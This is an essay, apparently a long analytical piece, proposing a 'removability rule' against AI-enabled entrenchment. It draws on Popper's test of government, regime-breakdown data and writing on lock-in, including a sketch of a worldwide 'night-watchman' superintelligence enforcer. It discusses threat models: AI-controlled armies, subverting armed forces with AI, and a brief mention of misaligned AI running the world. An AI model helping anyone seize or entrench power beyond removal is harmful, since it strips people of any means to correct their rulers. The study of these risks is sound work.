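# Removability of rulers as a minimal rule against AI-enabled entrenchment

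## The rule and the problem it answers

The removability rule is a proposed limit on governments in a world with very capable AI. It permits any regime whose rulers somebody can still remove and forbids only mechanisms that make removal impossible, such as fully automated security forces or total surveillance. Under the rule, it makes no difference whether a government holds elections, governs well or came to power legally.

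Suppose a general in one country marches human troops into the capital, arrests the cabinet and declares himself head of state. In another country, an elected president, with the legislature's consent, replaces the police with machines that obey only him. Only the general has clearly broken the law. But he still depends on soldiers who can refuse orders and officers who can overthrow him, while the president no longer depends on anyone who could do either. An authority applying the removability rule would therefore leave the general in place and stop the president's machines. An authority applying a ban on coups would stop the general, and would act against the president only if he broke the law to stay in office.

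No published text appears to state the rule in exactly this form, but its parts have separate sources. The removability test comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who judged governments by whether people could get rid of them without bloodshed. The fear that AI could make rule permanent comes from a small literature on the long-term future, much of it on the website of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The choice to ban mechanisms resembles a proposal by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and closing the loophole that lets US agencies buy citizens' data in bulk. Amodei wants these measures as part of a programme for keeping democracies strong and drawing other countries towards them, whereas the removability rule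 states no preference for democracy.

People who talk of removing a government can mean removing a person, a group or a system. Here, the ruler is the person in charge. The ruling group is the body that supplies rulers, such as a party, a royal family or an officer corps. The system is the set of rules that determines who becomes ruler. In 1964 the Soviet Union had a ruler who could be removed but a ruling group that, for the time being, could not. The leaders of the Communist Party pushed out Nikita Khrushchev, and the party went on governing for another 27 years.

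### Why some writers expect permanent rule

Governments have so far been bad at lasting. Hitler intended his Reich to last a thousand years, but it ended after twelve. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) examined why states have failed to stay stable and which of those causes would remain after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The causes they identify are foreign invasion, the ageing and death of leaders whose successors wanted something else, new technologies that favoured new values (as the printing press helped Protestantism), and rebellion by people inside the state.

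They answer that AGI could weaken all of these. A world government, or anything close to one, would have no foreign enemies. AI officials would not age. A coalition that already dominated the economy and had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted would be unlikely to lose to a weaker faction because of one new invention. Once machines do the work of soldiers and police, no human supporters are left to defect, and a rebelling population much weaker than the state cannot win without defectors.

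The evidence is mixed on how much ageing limits entrenchment. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who held that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing disappeared. Both can be true, since one concerns ideology and the other tenure. But if Sandberg is roughly right, dictators usually lose power for reasons other than old age, and immortality alone would extend their rule only slightly. It would matter far more if they could no longer lose power in other ways, which is a reason to worry about preserving those ways before worrying about longevity.

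In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill described how a dominant power might make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then either let that AGI run the country or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in many locations so that no single attack could destroy it, and periodically reload the original to check whether the working copies had drifted. MacAskill compares reloading the original to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. As a cruder example, he imagines a Stalin who, in the 1950s, could have copied his mind into every seat of the Politburo and every post in the army and police.

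Rulers can entrench themselves gradually. Suppose a world government's leaders can secure ten years in power, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. They don't need a plan for permanent rule at the start. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It could make permanent rule hard to prevent, because the point of no return may come while the regime still looks ordinary and its hold on power still looks temporary.

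Entrenchment is any change that lowers the annual removal rate, which is the probability that a ruler or ruling group in power at the start of a year loses power against its will during that year. At a steady rate of 10 percent, a ruler has about a one in three chance of lasting another ten years, compared with about nine in ten at 1 percent. Lock-in is the end state of this gradual process, in which some feature of the world has become very likely to last for a very long time. This is close to a definition by Stafforini and Vandermerwe, which *What is lock-in* compares with several others.

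Other writers define lock-in by what is possible. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord had in mind features of civilisation that are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues did not use this definition because it requires specifying who could make the change and what options they would have. MacAskill adds that defining lock-in by impossibility misses the central case, in which the people in power could change course at any time but won't. The word "removable" has the same difficulty, and one way to avoid it is to use a probability of removal.

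Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that such stability would be feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would want it. They are fairly confident that a society on Earth could stay fixed for millions of years, since it could stagnate. They put the chance that a society could stay fixed for a trillion years at 20 percent or more. They consider the weakest part of their argument to be the claim that AI systems would keep the values their makers gave them. If nobody learns to control such systems, they think misaligned AI would probably run the world, in which case no human ruler would be entrenched either. The removability rule does not depend on such long timescales, because a regime that nobody could remove for a century would be enough to justify it.

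The removability rule covers only lock-in by a ruling person or group, whereas MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than whether a particular individual or regime stays in power. A country could change its rulers every few years while every candidate held the same fixed beliefs, and the rule would do nothing to prevent this.

### The night-watchman proposal

If rulers can make themselves irremovable, their own citizens by definition cannot undo it, so somebody has to prevent it beforehand or intervene from outside. This could be the role of an enforcer, a body or AI system with worldwide power to uphold a short list of prohibitions. The same AI technology that could entrench rulers also makes such an enforcer conceivable. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rival states could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise between them, then arm those systems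 to uphold it. This would solve the old problem that neither side can trust the other to keep its word.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is the fullest short sketch of such an enforcer. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. An AI alignment researcher wrote the post after a week's visit to Forethought, and learned only afterwards that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had worked on a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022. The name comes from the "night-watchman state" in political theory, which Robert Nozick popularised. It is the smallest possible government, which only protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. The proposed ASI would do the same job between countries.

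The rule is meant for a world in which the United States and China are racing towards ASI, the last stretch takes a year or two at most, and researchers have more or less worked out how to make AI systems trustworthy. This period is still dangerous. If many people have access to powerful AI, a small group can release an engineered virus. If only a few do, a country that is falling behind may prefer nuclear war to an enemy's permanent advantage. So the leading powers agree to build a single AI system whose job is to keep the peace.

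In the central cases, the night watchman would stop countries from invading each other and prevent catastrophes such as genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. National governments would still handle one-off murders and ordinary disputes. The night watchman would watch the world closely enough to prevent these invasions and catastrophes, and the author hopes it would watch no more closely than that. It would block the training of rival superintelligences or audit them, while improving itself so that the limit on everyone else's AI could be raised. Two further duties go well beyond Nozick. The night watchman would refuse to recognise early claims to large parts of space, on the grounds that today's governments can't speak for future people and don't know what they would be signing away. It would also prevent extortion and other underhanded tactics in negotiations between states.

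The system is supposed to use force only rarely. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would first announce that the invasion would fail. If Russia invaded anyway, the system would destroy the invading force's weapons without injuring anyone.

Much depends on whether rival powers would accept this, and the author is optimistic that they would. They would first bargain over a written list of duties, then open the training process to inspection so that each could check that the system had learned the agreed list and that nobody had hidden a back door in it. The author's model is the US Constitution. The states disagreed bitterly about slavery and representation, but a wide range of compromises was better for all of them than no union. An agreement may require ugly concessions. The author would prefer that China not invade Taiwan, but accepts that an explicit exception for an invasion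 might be necessary to get China to sign.

One reader of the post doubted that any major country would give up invasion as a last resort. Another remarked that powerful states have seldom deferred to impartial judges, even though impartial human judges have always been available. The optimistic case depends on the system being more trustworthy than any human court and on the alternative being frightening enough. The post argues for both points only briefly. The comparison with the Constitution is also weaker than it looks, because the thirteen states had just fought a war on the same side.

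### The missing test

The proposal has two sentences on domestic tyranny. One is a general warning against permanent lock-in early in the transition. The other reads: "One type of lock-in is entrenched, AI-enforced authoritarianism." The proposal lists preventing lock-in among the night watchman's duties, so the night watchman should presumably stop such a regime, but the proposal doesn't specify when the regime counts as entrenched or what the night watchman would then do about it.

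A commenter identified the problem by asking who could intervene if a state became brutally oppressive to its own citizens, or began a genocide against a regional minority that then tried to secede. The post covers genocide, which is on its list of catastrophes, but leaves open secession and the larger class of cases in which a government kills few people, invades nobody and ensures that it can never lose power.

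An enforcer needs a test that identifies some domestic changes as intolerable but that governments of very different kinds might still accept. The word "authoritarianism" alone doesn't provide one. A broad definition would cover the Chinese government, whose agreement the plan needs, and a requirement that every country hold free elections would have the same problem. But if the definition were narrow enough to reassure every signatory, it might cover no government at all.

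One candidate is a coup ban, which forbids seizing state power by force or illegally, whatever regime results. A coup here means a forced, illegal seizure of executive power by people inside the state. A self-coup is an illegal extension of power by a ruler already in office, as when Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, sent the army to close the congress in 1992. The ban covers both, as well as armed takeovers by outsiders. Because it takes each country's existing law as its baseline, it protects whoever holds office under that law, whether an elected cabinet or a hereditary dictator.

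The other candidate is the removability rule. It differs from a coup ban in how it treats three routes to power that Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, described in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. Conspirators could use AI to subvert the existing armed forces, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled army. Both would break a coup ban. In the third route, elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on their power, which breaks the ban only if they act illegally. A leader with the votes to change the law first would comply with it. Under the removability rule, the enforcer must ask in all three cases whether anyone could still remove the people who end up in charge, regardless of whether they gained power legally.

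Judging whether a ruler can be removed requires different evidence from judging whether a coup has occurred. A coup happens on a particular day, so an enforcer could wait for it and respond. Removability is an ongoing condition, and the enforcer must estimate how an attempt at removal would go when perhaps nobody has made one. It must do this before the machines that could entrench the ruler are in place, because afterwards the enforcer may be the only party still able to remove the ruler.

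## Popper's test for governments, and how the rule departs from it

Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in New Zealand during the Second World War, and regarded it as his contribution to the war against Hitler. He thought political philosophers should ask how to set up a state so that people could get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Since Plato, in his view, they had wrongly asked who should rule instead, and had answered that it should be the best men, God's representatives, the workers or the people.

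Popper restated this test for more than forty years, and the wording shifted. In the second volume of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a government counts as democratic if the ruled can dismiss it without bloodshed. He added that a majority can also rule tyrannically, for instance if everyone under six feet tall voted to make everyone taller pay all the taxes. He therefore held that rulers must leave minorities able to work for peaceful change, and that a government without institutions that allow this is a tyranny. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an article for *Der Spiegel*, he sorted all states into two kinds by whether it is possible to get rid of the government without bloodshed. He disregarded what states were called, so Denmark passed although it was a monarchy, while the German Democratic Republic failed. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), written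 for *The Economist*, he described democracy as a rule of law under which a majority vote can dismiss the government.

Popper's 1987 division leaves out who removes the ruler. Taken literally, it might count the Soviet Union of 1964 as a democracy, because Khrushchev's colleagues removed him without bloodshed. Popper plainly didn't intend this, since in the same article he calls the ballot the best method and ends by endorsing a majority's power to dismiss the government. But the division is the closest he came to the removability rule, which also leaves open who removes the ruler.

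Popper rejected legitimacy, the idea that some rulers have a right to rule because of where their power comes from. In his 1988 article, he calls the principle vicious and sketches its history. Roman emperors first drew their legitimacy from the army's acclamation and later from God. The English revolutionaries of the 1640s moved the divine right from the king to the people, and Cromwell immediately used it to set up a dictatorship. On Popper's account, British democracy grew only after 1688, when Parliament installed a monarchy of doubtful legitimacy and the British stopped arguing seriously about who had the right to rule. This history covers fourteen centuries in a few paragraphs and proves little, but it explains why Popper cared more about how rulers can be removed than about how they came to power. The removability rule also disregards how rulers came to power, though whether that makes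 it neutral is a separate question.

### The argument in premises

Popper didn't number the steps of his argument, but they come to roughly this:

1. Rulers make serious mistakes, and some rulers are bad.
2. No way of choosing rulers reliably keeps the bad ones out.
3. Removing a bad ruler corrects the mistake, or at least stops it.
4. Rulers whom people can remove have a reason to govern well.
5. Violent removal is costly and often brings in new tyrants.

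Popper concluded that a state should let people remove their rulers without violence, and that a majority vote is the simplest way to do it.

Rulers with AI advisers better informed than any cabinet might make fewer serious mistakes, but Popper's objection to political plans for making people happy suggests that even a ruler with perfect information could impose the wrong version of happiness. Buráň (2025), in *Was Karl Popper a Civic Republican?*, describes Popper's view that people differ too much in what they count as happiness for anyone to show rationally whose version should come first.

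Popper's evidence that nobody can reliably pick good rulers is mostly historical. The Athenians knew that a popular vote might give a leader tyrannical powers, so they used ostracism to banish men as a precaution, without a trial or finding of guilt. The premise is easy to defend if it means that every method of selection sometimes fails. The claim that selection hardly matters would be much harder to defend, and Popper didn't believe it. He compared institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design. In the *Der Spiegel* article he also wanted the opposition party to be as good and strong as possible, because otherwise voters keep a bad government for fear that the alternative would be no better. The quality of the available candidates therefore still affects how much good removal does, although Popper had set it aside along with "Who should rule?"

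The premise that removal corrects errors needs the most qualification. Suppose that half of all new rulers are good, and that bad rulers face an annual removal rate of 10 percent and good ones 5 percent. Good rulers then last 20 years on average and bad ones 10, so the country spends two thirds of its time under good rulers. If the people doing the removing get it backwards, the figure falls to one third. If they remove good and bad rulers at the same rate, it is one half, exactly what chance would give. In general, let *p* be the chance that a new ruler is good, *b* the annual removal rate for bad rulers and *g* the rate for good ones. The long-run share of time under good rulers is

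*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*g*),

which is greater than *p* only when *b* is greater than *g*. Removal corrects errors, in other words, only when it hits bad rulers more often than good ones. Even this assumes that each new ruler is a fresh draw, which won't be true if one ruling group supplies them all.

Popper's philosophy of science doesn't fill this gap. He compared testing a moral or political proposal by imagining its consequences to testing a theory by experiment. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, objects that imagining a decision's consequences doesn't show which ones are acceptable. That takes a further standard, and Cornelissen finds little in Popper beyond an appeal to creeds that many people already hold. The objection also applies to removal, because the fall of a government, unlike a failed experiment, isn't evidence against what was tested and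 shows only that people with enough power wanted the government gone.

The premise about incentives is more secure, but it depends on voters knowing whom to blame. This was Popper's main complaint about proportional representation. Coalition partners share responsibility, so voters can't judge any one of them, and a party that loses its majority may stay in office by recruiting a small ally. He preferred two large parties, each of which would have to examine itself after a defeat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that he overlooked divided government in the United States, where one party seldom controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and where voters have much the same trouble. Popper's articles on elections also leave out that a ruler who fears removal has a reason to make removal harder, as well as a reason to govern well. What the ruler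 does depends partly on which is easier, and cheap machines for surveillance and policing would make it easier to prevent removal.

Popper expected little from people who win power by violence. Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* reprints a passage in which he considers the aftermath of a workers' revolution. He thought the leaders who survived the fighting and the purges would most likely form a new ruling class and use the revolution's ideology to hide the fact. Russia after 1917 fits this well, but Portugal, where army officers overthrew a dictatorship in 1974 with very few deaths and the country elected a constituent assembly a year later, fits it badly. Popper's generalisation is a reasonable warning about revolutions, but it can't support the claim that only a vote ever improves a government.

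### Removal without real choice

Theories like Popper's are called minimal because they demand so little of a democracy. Critics object that the power to remove a government may be of little use to voters who know almost nothing about what it has done, or whose only alternative is a party much like it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper's theory didn't depend on a well-informed or judicious public. He still wanted one, and in a note to *The Open Society*, available as *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy*, he recommended some form of majority vote together with institutions that keep the public well informed, adding that no means of controlling a government is infallible. But he treated an informed public as a supplement and left it out of his short criterion.

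The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf raised a different difficulty in Project Syndicate in January 2004. He valued Popper's definition because it avoids arguments about the rule of the people and doesn't make every desirable social goal part of democracy. But he thought it didn't help when voters remove a government that believes in democracy and install one that doesn't. That removal meets Popper's test, but the new government may not allow another.

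The political scientist Adam Przeworski defended the minimal theory in a 1999 essay, *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*. He conceded to its critics that elections don't reliably produce rational decisions, faithful representation or economic equality, but argued that they let people who disagree change governments without killing each other. To explain how, he imagined a coin toss that decides at regular intervals whether the government stays in office. Nobody chooses anything, and the government gains nothing by performing well. The losing side may still accept the result, because a party that expects to have its turn later can do better by waiting than by fighting. The coin can therefore keep the peace even though it corrects no errors, since it removes good and bad rulers at the same rate.

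Przeworski argues that voting provides information that a coin toss can't. The vote count shows both sides roughly how many people each could bring to a fight, so the losers learn what they would probably lose by rebelling. He acknowledges that this argument weakens once professionals with advanced equipment fight the wars, because the number of people on each side then no longer predicts who would win.

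This matters for the removability rule because, if Przeworski is right, peaceful removal by ballot depends partly on the possibility of removal by force. A government that had replaced its soldiers and police with obedient machines would then have one less reason to leave after losing an election. Habit, law and conscience might still make it leave. The Ethics Centre's *Trump and tyrannicide* attributes the peacefulness of democracy to "losers' consent", and people often give that consent without calculating their chances in a civil war. But if only conscience keeps a ruler out of office, nobody could have forced that ruler out.

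### The benevolent ruler nobody can remove

Popper opposed permanent rule even by a good ruler. In the 1988 article, he wrote that even a benevolent dictator would take away everyone else's responsibility, and with it their human rights and duties. He had gone further elsewhere, and Buráň quotes his view that a benevolent tyrant is more dangerous than a malevolent one, because it is dangerous to govern from a wish to make people happy.

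In a paper he read in Venice in 1954, which Buráň also quotes, Popper imagined a world in which everyone was as gentle as an angel and never harmed anyone. Some people would still be stronger than others. The weak would have no legal right to live unharmed, and would owe the strong gratitude for tolerating them. Popper thought that anyone who found this unsatisfactory must want a state that protects people by right. Buráň compares his position with that of Philip Pettit, a philosopher who defines freedom as not being subject to another person's arbitrary will. Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do as she likes but could withdraw his permission at any time.

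These are good reasons to prefer democracy to any dictatorship, but they give no reason to prefer a removable dictator to an entrenched one. If only a dozen colonels can overthrow a general, everyone else in the country is still in Nora's position. A defender of the removability rule has to argue against the benevolent entrenched ruler on different grounds, namely that people cannot reliably select one. Someone must judge that this ruler, unlike all the others who have seemed good to their supporters, is good enough to make permanent. That judgement has to be right about the ruler now, about how the ruler will change, and about whoever or whatever takes over afterwards, because nobody can undo it if it is wrong.

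Keeping every ruler removable also means that worse people can overthrow a good one. By the arithmetic above, removability raises the average quality of government only if bad rulers fall more often than good ones. If they fall equally often, a country that keeps its rulers removable gets the same average quality as one that accepts a single permanent ruler. It avoids the chance of permanent bad government but gives up the chance of permanent good government. Preferring that exchange requires some aversion to risk, or the belief that the worst rulers do more harm than the best do good. Popper held something close to this belief. He chose democracy because he was certain that dictatorship was evil, though he conceded that the goodness of democracy was doubtful.

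Popper also denied that people could vote away the power to dismiss their government. If democracy means the majority's right to rule, a vote for a tyrant creates a paradox, because respecting the vote ends majority rule and overriding it violates majority rule. Requiring a two-thirds or three-quarters majority to change the constitution doesn't help, since this departs from the principle that a simple majority is the source of power and still leaves a legal way to abolish democracy. Popper avoided the paradox by starting from the aim of preventing tyranny. On that basis, no majority, however large, may give up the rule of law that lets people remove the government. In 1945 he had described giving it up as the one type of legal change that a democratic constitution should exclude, an idea that also bears on what an enforcer may prohibit.

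This also gives Popper a partial reply to Dahrendorf. Voters are allowed to elect people who don't believe in democracy, but winning doesn't entitle those people to abolish elections. The reply works as long as somebody can stop them from doing so.

### Detection and cost

The physicist David Deutsch revised Popper's test in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He judges political institutions by how easy they make it to detect that a ruler or policy is a mistake and to remove either without violence. He includes policies because a new ruler may continue an old mistake. His focus on detection adds part of what critics of minimal democracy found missing, since institutions pass his test only if people can learn enough to remove bad rulers more often than good ones. A state that counted votes honestly but censored all news of its failures would satisfy Popper's short formula and do badly on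 Deutsch's test.

In April 2026, Samuel Kuypers proposed a broader change in *The Cost of Bad Rulers*. He argues that violence is only one of the costs of replacing a ruler, and that good political systems minimise the total. A peaceful replacement can still be slow, wasteful or badly informed. He extends the idea to nationalised industries, where voters would have to learn a great deal about management to replace a bad manager, and to families, where children can hardly replace their parents at all. He concludes that parents should use their authority with great restraint, because nobody can realistically take it away.

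Kuypers's preferred remedy is decentralisation, and much of the case for it concerns people's ability to leave, as when customers change suppliers or Swiss cantons compete for taxpayers. But a government could let its critics emigrate and still become impossible to remove. Kuypers's standard also needs a limit on how easy replacement can be. If it were very easy, small groups could topple good governments as easily as bad ones, which was one of Popper's complaints about coalitions.

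Popper's two kinds of state can be turned into a scale of how much people must sacrifice to remove a ruler, with little required in an election, more in a coup and a great deal in a civil war. Popper drew his line where violence begins, while the removability rule draws its line near the far end of the scale, where no group of people could remove the ruler through any sacrifice they could make.

### What the rule changes

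The removability rule drops Popper's conditions that removal be bloodless and that it happen by vote, so removal by generals, party colleagues or a crowd in the capital may count. It also turns his advice to constitution designers into a prohibition to be imposed on states from outside. The rule permits a military junta, a one-party state or an absolute monarchy with human guards, all of which Popper would class as tyrannies.

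Popper considered whether a tyrant's need for supporters makes tyranny tolerable and thought it didn't. In a passage that Buráň quotes, he wrote that a tyrant may have to bribe part of the population, but that without institutions those people can't claim the benefits as a right. The tyrant can drop them and buy support from another group. The possibility of removal by insiders gives a ruler a reason to satisfy those insiders, and perhaps nobody else. A defender of the removability rule should grant this, because the rule is not a standard of good government and a vile regime can satisfy it.

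The rule divides Popper's category of tyranny by whether a regime can still fall. Popper had less reason to make this distinction because every tyranny could fall when he was writing. By his test, Portugal's dictatorship and a hypothetical copy of it with an automated army would both be tyrannies, but only the real one could have ended in an officers' revolt and an election. The rule's supporters care most about keeping that possibility open.

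Popper's premises support this weaker rule to different degrees. The premise that rulers make serious mistakes supports it fully. The premise that nobody can reliably choose good rulers supports it even more strongly than it supports elections, because a bad choice matters most when it is permanent. The premise about correcting errors applies only in part. When the Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev, it quickly reversed his unpopular division of the party into industrial and agricultural branches, which it regarded as a mistake. But it also removed the man who had denounced Stalin, and ordinary citizens had no say in which of his policies counted as errors. The incentive to govern well is similarly reduced to an incentive to please whoever could carry out a removal. Popper's premise about violence doesn't support the rule, and it is a reason not to treat a country's openness to coups as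 good enough.

The change from advice to prohibition is smaller than it looks. Popper preferred to state political demands negatively because he thought people agree more easily on evils to eliminate than on goods to pursue. A short list of forbidden mechanisms fits that preference, and he had already proposed prohibiting one kind of constitutional change. Cornelissen doubts that agreement on an evil settles as much as Popper hoped, since the relief of suffering can be urgent without being the highest aim in life. A similar doubt applies to the removability rule, because governments might agree that permanent tyranny is terrible and still disagree about whether their own permanent rule would be tyranny.

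An outside power that enforces the prohibition has no precedent in Popper's argument. In the 1988 article he called democracy worth dying for, but he thought it would be wrong even to try to persuade others of this.

### Violence as a last resort

Popper was not a pacifist, though he counted himself among the "hopeful enemies of violence" in his essay *Utopia and Violence*. In *The Open Society*, he wrote that people should change the status quo only by law, compromise or arbitration, except where no legal procedure exists for revising it. Buráň quotes this exception, which Popper develops in the book's chapter on social revolution. In that chapter, Popper sided with the medieval and Renaissance Christian writers who had permitted the killing of tyrants. He held that violence is justified under a tyranny that makes peaceful reform impossible, and that the only aim of such violence should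 be a state in which peaceful reform is possible. He allowed one other use of political violence, the defence of an existing democracy against attack.

Under this standard, a colonel who overthrows a general to take his place has no justification. Under the removability rule, the colonel's success is evidence that the general's regime was permissible, whatever the colonel's motives. The two judgements are compatible because the rule concerns whether a removal could succeed and gives nobody permission to attempt one. The rule therefore avoids Jeremy Bentham's objection, cited by The Ethics Centre, that a right to resist oppression leaves too much to individual judgement and could end in anarchy. A government that complied with the rule could still outlaw rebellion and arrest plotters, but it could not build a system that made every plot certain to fail.

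Popper's last resort depends on the same possibility, because permission to overthrow a tyrant when no peaceful way exists is useless if no violent way exists either. Popper expected a violent way to exist because, as long as one man can't gather enough physical power to dominate everybody else, he must depend on his helpers. Even the most powerful tyrant, Popper wrote, needs his secret police, his henchmen and his hangmen. In 1945, people could take it for granted that no one man could gather that much power.

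## What it means for a ruler to be removable

In October 1981, Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, hoping to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same group went on governing by the same basic rules. The assassination shows that Egypt's government was removable if "removable" refers to the president, but it doesn't show whether the group around him could be removed.

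The phrase "can be removed" does not specify who or what can be removed, which people can do it, how much they may have to sacrifice, or how likely removal must be and over what period. The answers determine which regimes the removability rule forbids, so a treaty containing the rule would have to specify them all.

### The ruler, the ruling group or the system

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), distinguish three outcomes when an autocratic ruler loses power. In Egypt, a member of the same ruling group took over and the regime survived. In Iran in 1979, a different group, the Muslim clergy, replaced the Shah and set up a new autocracy. In Tunisia in 2011, soldiers and civilians who had supported the dictator Zine Ben Ali until he fled then helped move the country towards democracy.

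The three political scientists collected data on 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some point between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. About 45 percent of leadership changes also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

Geddes and colleagues define a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine the group from which leaders can come and who influences policy. A regime ends when power passes to a different ruling group, even if the new rulers look much like the old ones. For example, officers or former officers ran Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but Geddes and colleagues count three regimes in those years: an alliance between a populist faction of the army and civilian groups, a junta of senior commanders, and the personal rule of Hugo Banzer,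 a former colonel.

Rulers lose power more often than regimes do. In monarchies, about 5 percent of rulers lost power in a given year, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, compared with about 2 percent of regimes. In military regimes, the figures were 16 to 20 percent for rulers, depending on the source, and about 13 percent for regimes. A rule that required only the ruler to be removable would therefore be too easy to satisfy, since a party could automate its police, replace its leader every five years and stay in power permanently.

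Requiring the system of government to be removable as well would go too far. Switzerland has kept much the same system since the nineteenth century, and this shouldn't count as a violation of the rule. A system can also change without anyone losing power. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, treat the extension of the vote from men to all adults as the end of one regime and the start of another, although the same party may govern before and after. Even a constitution guarded by AI could satisfy the rule. *AGI and Lock-in* considers institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting. Under such a constitution, voters could still dismiss whoever governed.

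The system does matter when it reserves power for one part of the population. In South Africa before 1994, white voters could replace the governing party, as they did in 1948, but most of the population had no vote. If "ruling group" means the party in office, South Africa had a removable ruling group all along, and a machine police force that permanently kept black South Africans from voting would not have broken the rule. A defensible rule has to treat the white minority as the ruling group, because it supplied the rulers and was closed to everyone else. In an ordinary democracy, the group that supplies rulers includes nearly every adult, so few people are outside it and would need the power to remove it.

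A hereditary monarchy is easy to judge if the monarch has no real power and voters or parliament can dismiss the government. The Danish king, for example, isn't the ruler of Denmark in any sense that matters for the rule. Iran in the early 1950s was less clear, because it had a hereditary Shah but its prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, also had substantial power. Djuve and colleagues therefore treat the coup that overthrew Mossadegh in 1953 as the end of a regime. Geddes and colleagues count a single monarchy from 1925 to 1979, because the Shah could still choose governments and close down political competition. For the removability rule, the Shah's reserve powers matter more than Mossadegh's position. If a king can dismiss the government and voters can't dismiss him, he is the ruler, and the rule requires that somebody be able to remove him.

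Voters can lose the power to remove their rulers after gaining it, as happened in Nepal. The king accepted a constitutional monarchy in 1991, but the monarchy took power back in 2002 and held it until 2006. During the 1990s, Nepal's voters could dismiss their government, but their power to do so was not secure.

### Which people could do it

Of the 280 autocratic regimes in *all_gwf_periods*, an online summary of the Geddes data, 223 had ended by the end of 2010 and 57 were still in power. Military coups ended 77 of them, popular uprisings 38, and rebels or other fighters in civil wars 17. In 28 cases the incumbent lost an election, and in 31 an opponent won an election in which no incumbent ran. The other 32 belong to four smaller categories described in QoG's *Regime Failure*, a University of Gothenburg guide to the data: insiders changed the rules, a foreign power invaded or imposed a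 new government, a new autocratic leader rewrote the rules and stayed in office, or the state collapsed or ceased to exist.

If only elections counted as removal, the rule would forbid most autocracies, so it has to accept coups, even by a handful of officers. It still forbids an arrangement in which three people command a machine army and any two of them can dismiss the third, because those three are the ruling group and nobody outside it could remove them all.

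A ruler's own decision to resign can't count as removal, and neither can a decision by people or machines that always follow the ruler's orders. Otherwise every ruler would be removable by definition.

It is harder to decide whether removal by a foreign army should count. A dictator might automate his police and army so thoroughly that only an invasion could bring him down. If invasions count, an enforcer with worldwide power could remove him and every other ruler, so the rule would forbid nothing. A treaty could exclude the enforcer and still count other states, but then the dictator's compliance would depend on events abroad. He would satisfy the rule while a stronger neighbour was willing to invade, then violate it once that neighbour cut its defence budget, even if he had changed nothing at home.

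The rule should require that people inside the country could remove the ruler, perhaps with foreign help. Geddes and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare violent and peaceful regime collapses. They exclude three regimes that ended through foreign occupation (the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003) but include cases in which foreign troops joined a domestic opposition. Saddam Hussein's Iraq still satisfies the rule. Although an invasion ended his regime, he depended on human officers and guards, some of whom might have overthrown him.

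### What removal may cost

Popper wanted removal without bloodshed, a standard that would exclude many actual removals. Of the 223 regimes that ended, 125 ended without deaths, 44 with up to 25 deaths, 26 with between 26 and 1,000, and 28 with more than 1,000. The death toll is also hard to predict. In 1989, East Germany's communist leaders gave way to peaceful demonstrations, while about 1,100 people died in the Romanian revolution.

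The harm done in removing a ruler depends partly on what he expects to happen to him afterwards. In personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments, 69 percent of leaders faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 percent in regimes run by a dominant party. When a regime fell, its leader escaped all three fates in 60 percent of cases if the country became a democracy, and in 27 percent if a new autocracy took over. A ruler who expects to be killed has good reason to keep fighting, which increases the harm to everybody else. Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders who want such a ruler to negotiate may have to offer him safe exile.

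A strict limit on the harm that removing a ruler may cause, such as 25 deaths, would force the enforcer to forecast casualties and would forbid many regimes that people have succeeded in overthrowing. With no limit, the rule would permit a ruler who had planted nuclear weapons under his own cities and set them to explode if he lost office. His opponents could remove him only by destroying the country they hoped to save. One workable standard is that people could remove the ruler with no more harm than people have endured in past removals. Civil wars have sometimes killed hundreds of thousands, so this limit is extremely high, but the nuclear explosions would exceed it.

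### The odds over time

Let *h* be the annual removal rate. A regime survives any single year with probability 1 − *h*, and if the rate stays constant, its chance of surviving *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^*t*.

The Geddes data cover 4,587 years of autocratic rule, summed across countries. The 223 endings in that period give a breakdown rate of about 4.9 percent a year. At that rate, half of all regimes would end within 14 years, which matches the median Geddes and colleagues report. But some of these regimes gave up power more or less willingly. Lost elections, uprisings, coups and civil wars account for 160 of the endings, or about 3.5 percent a year.

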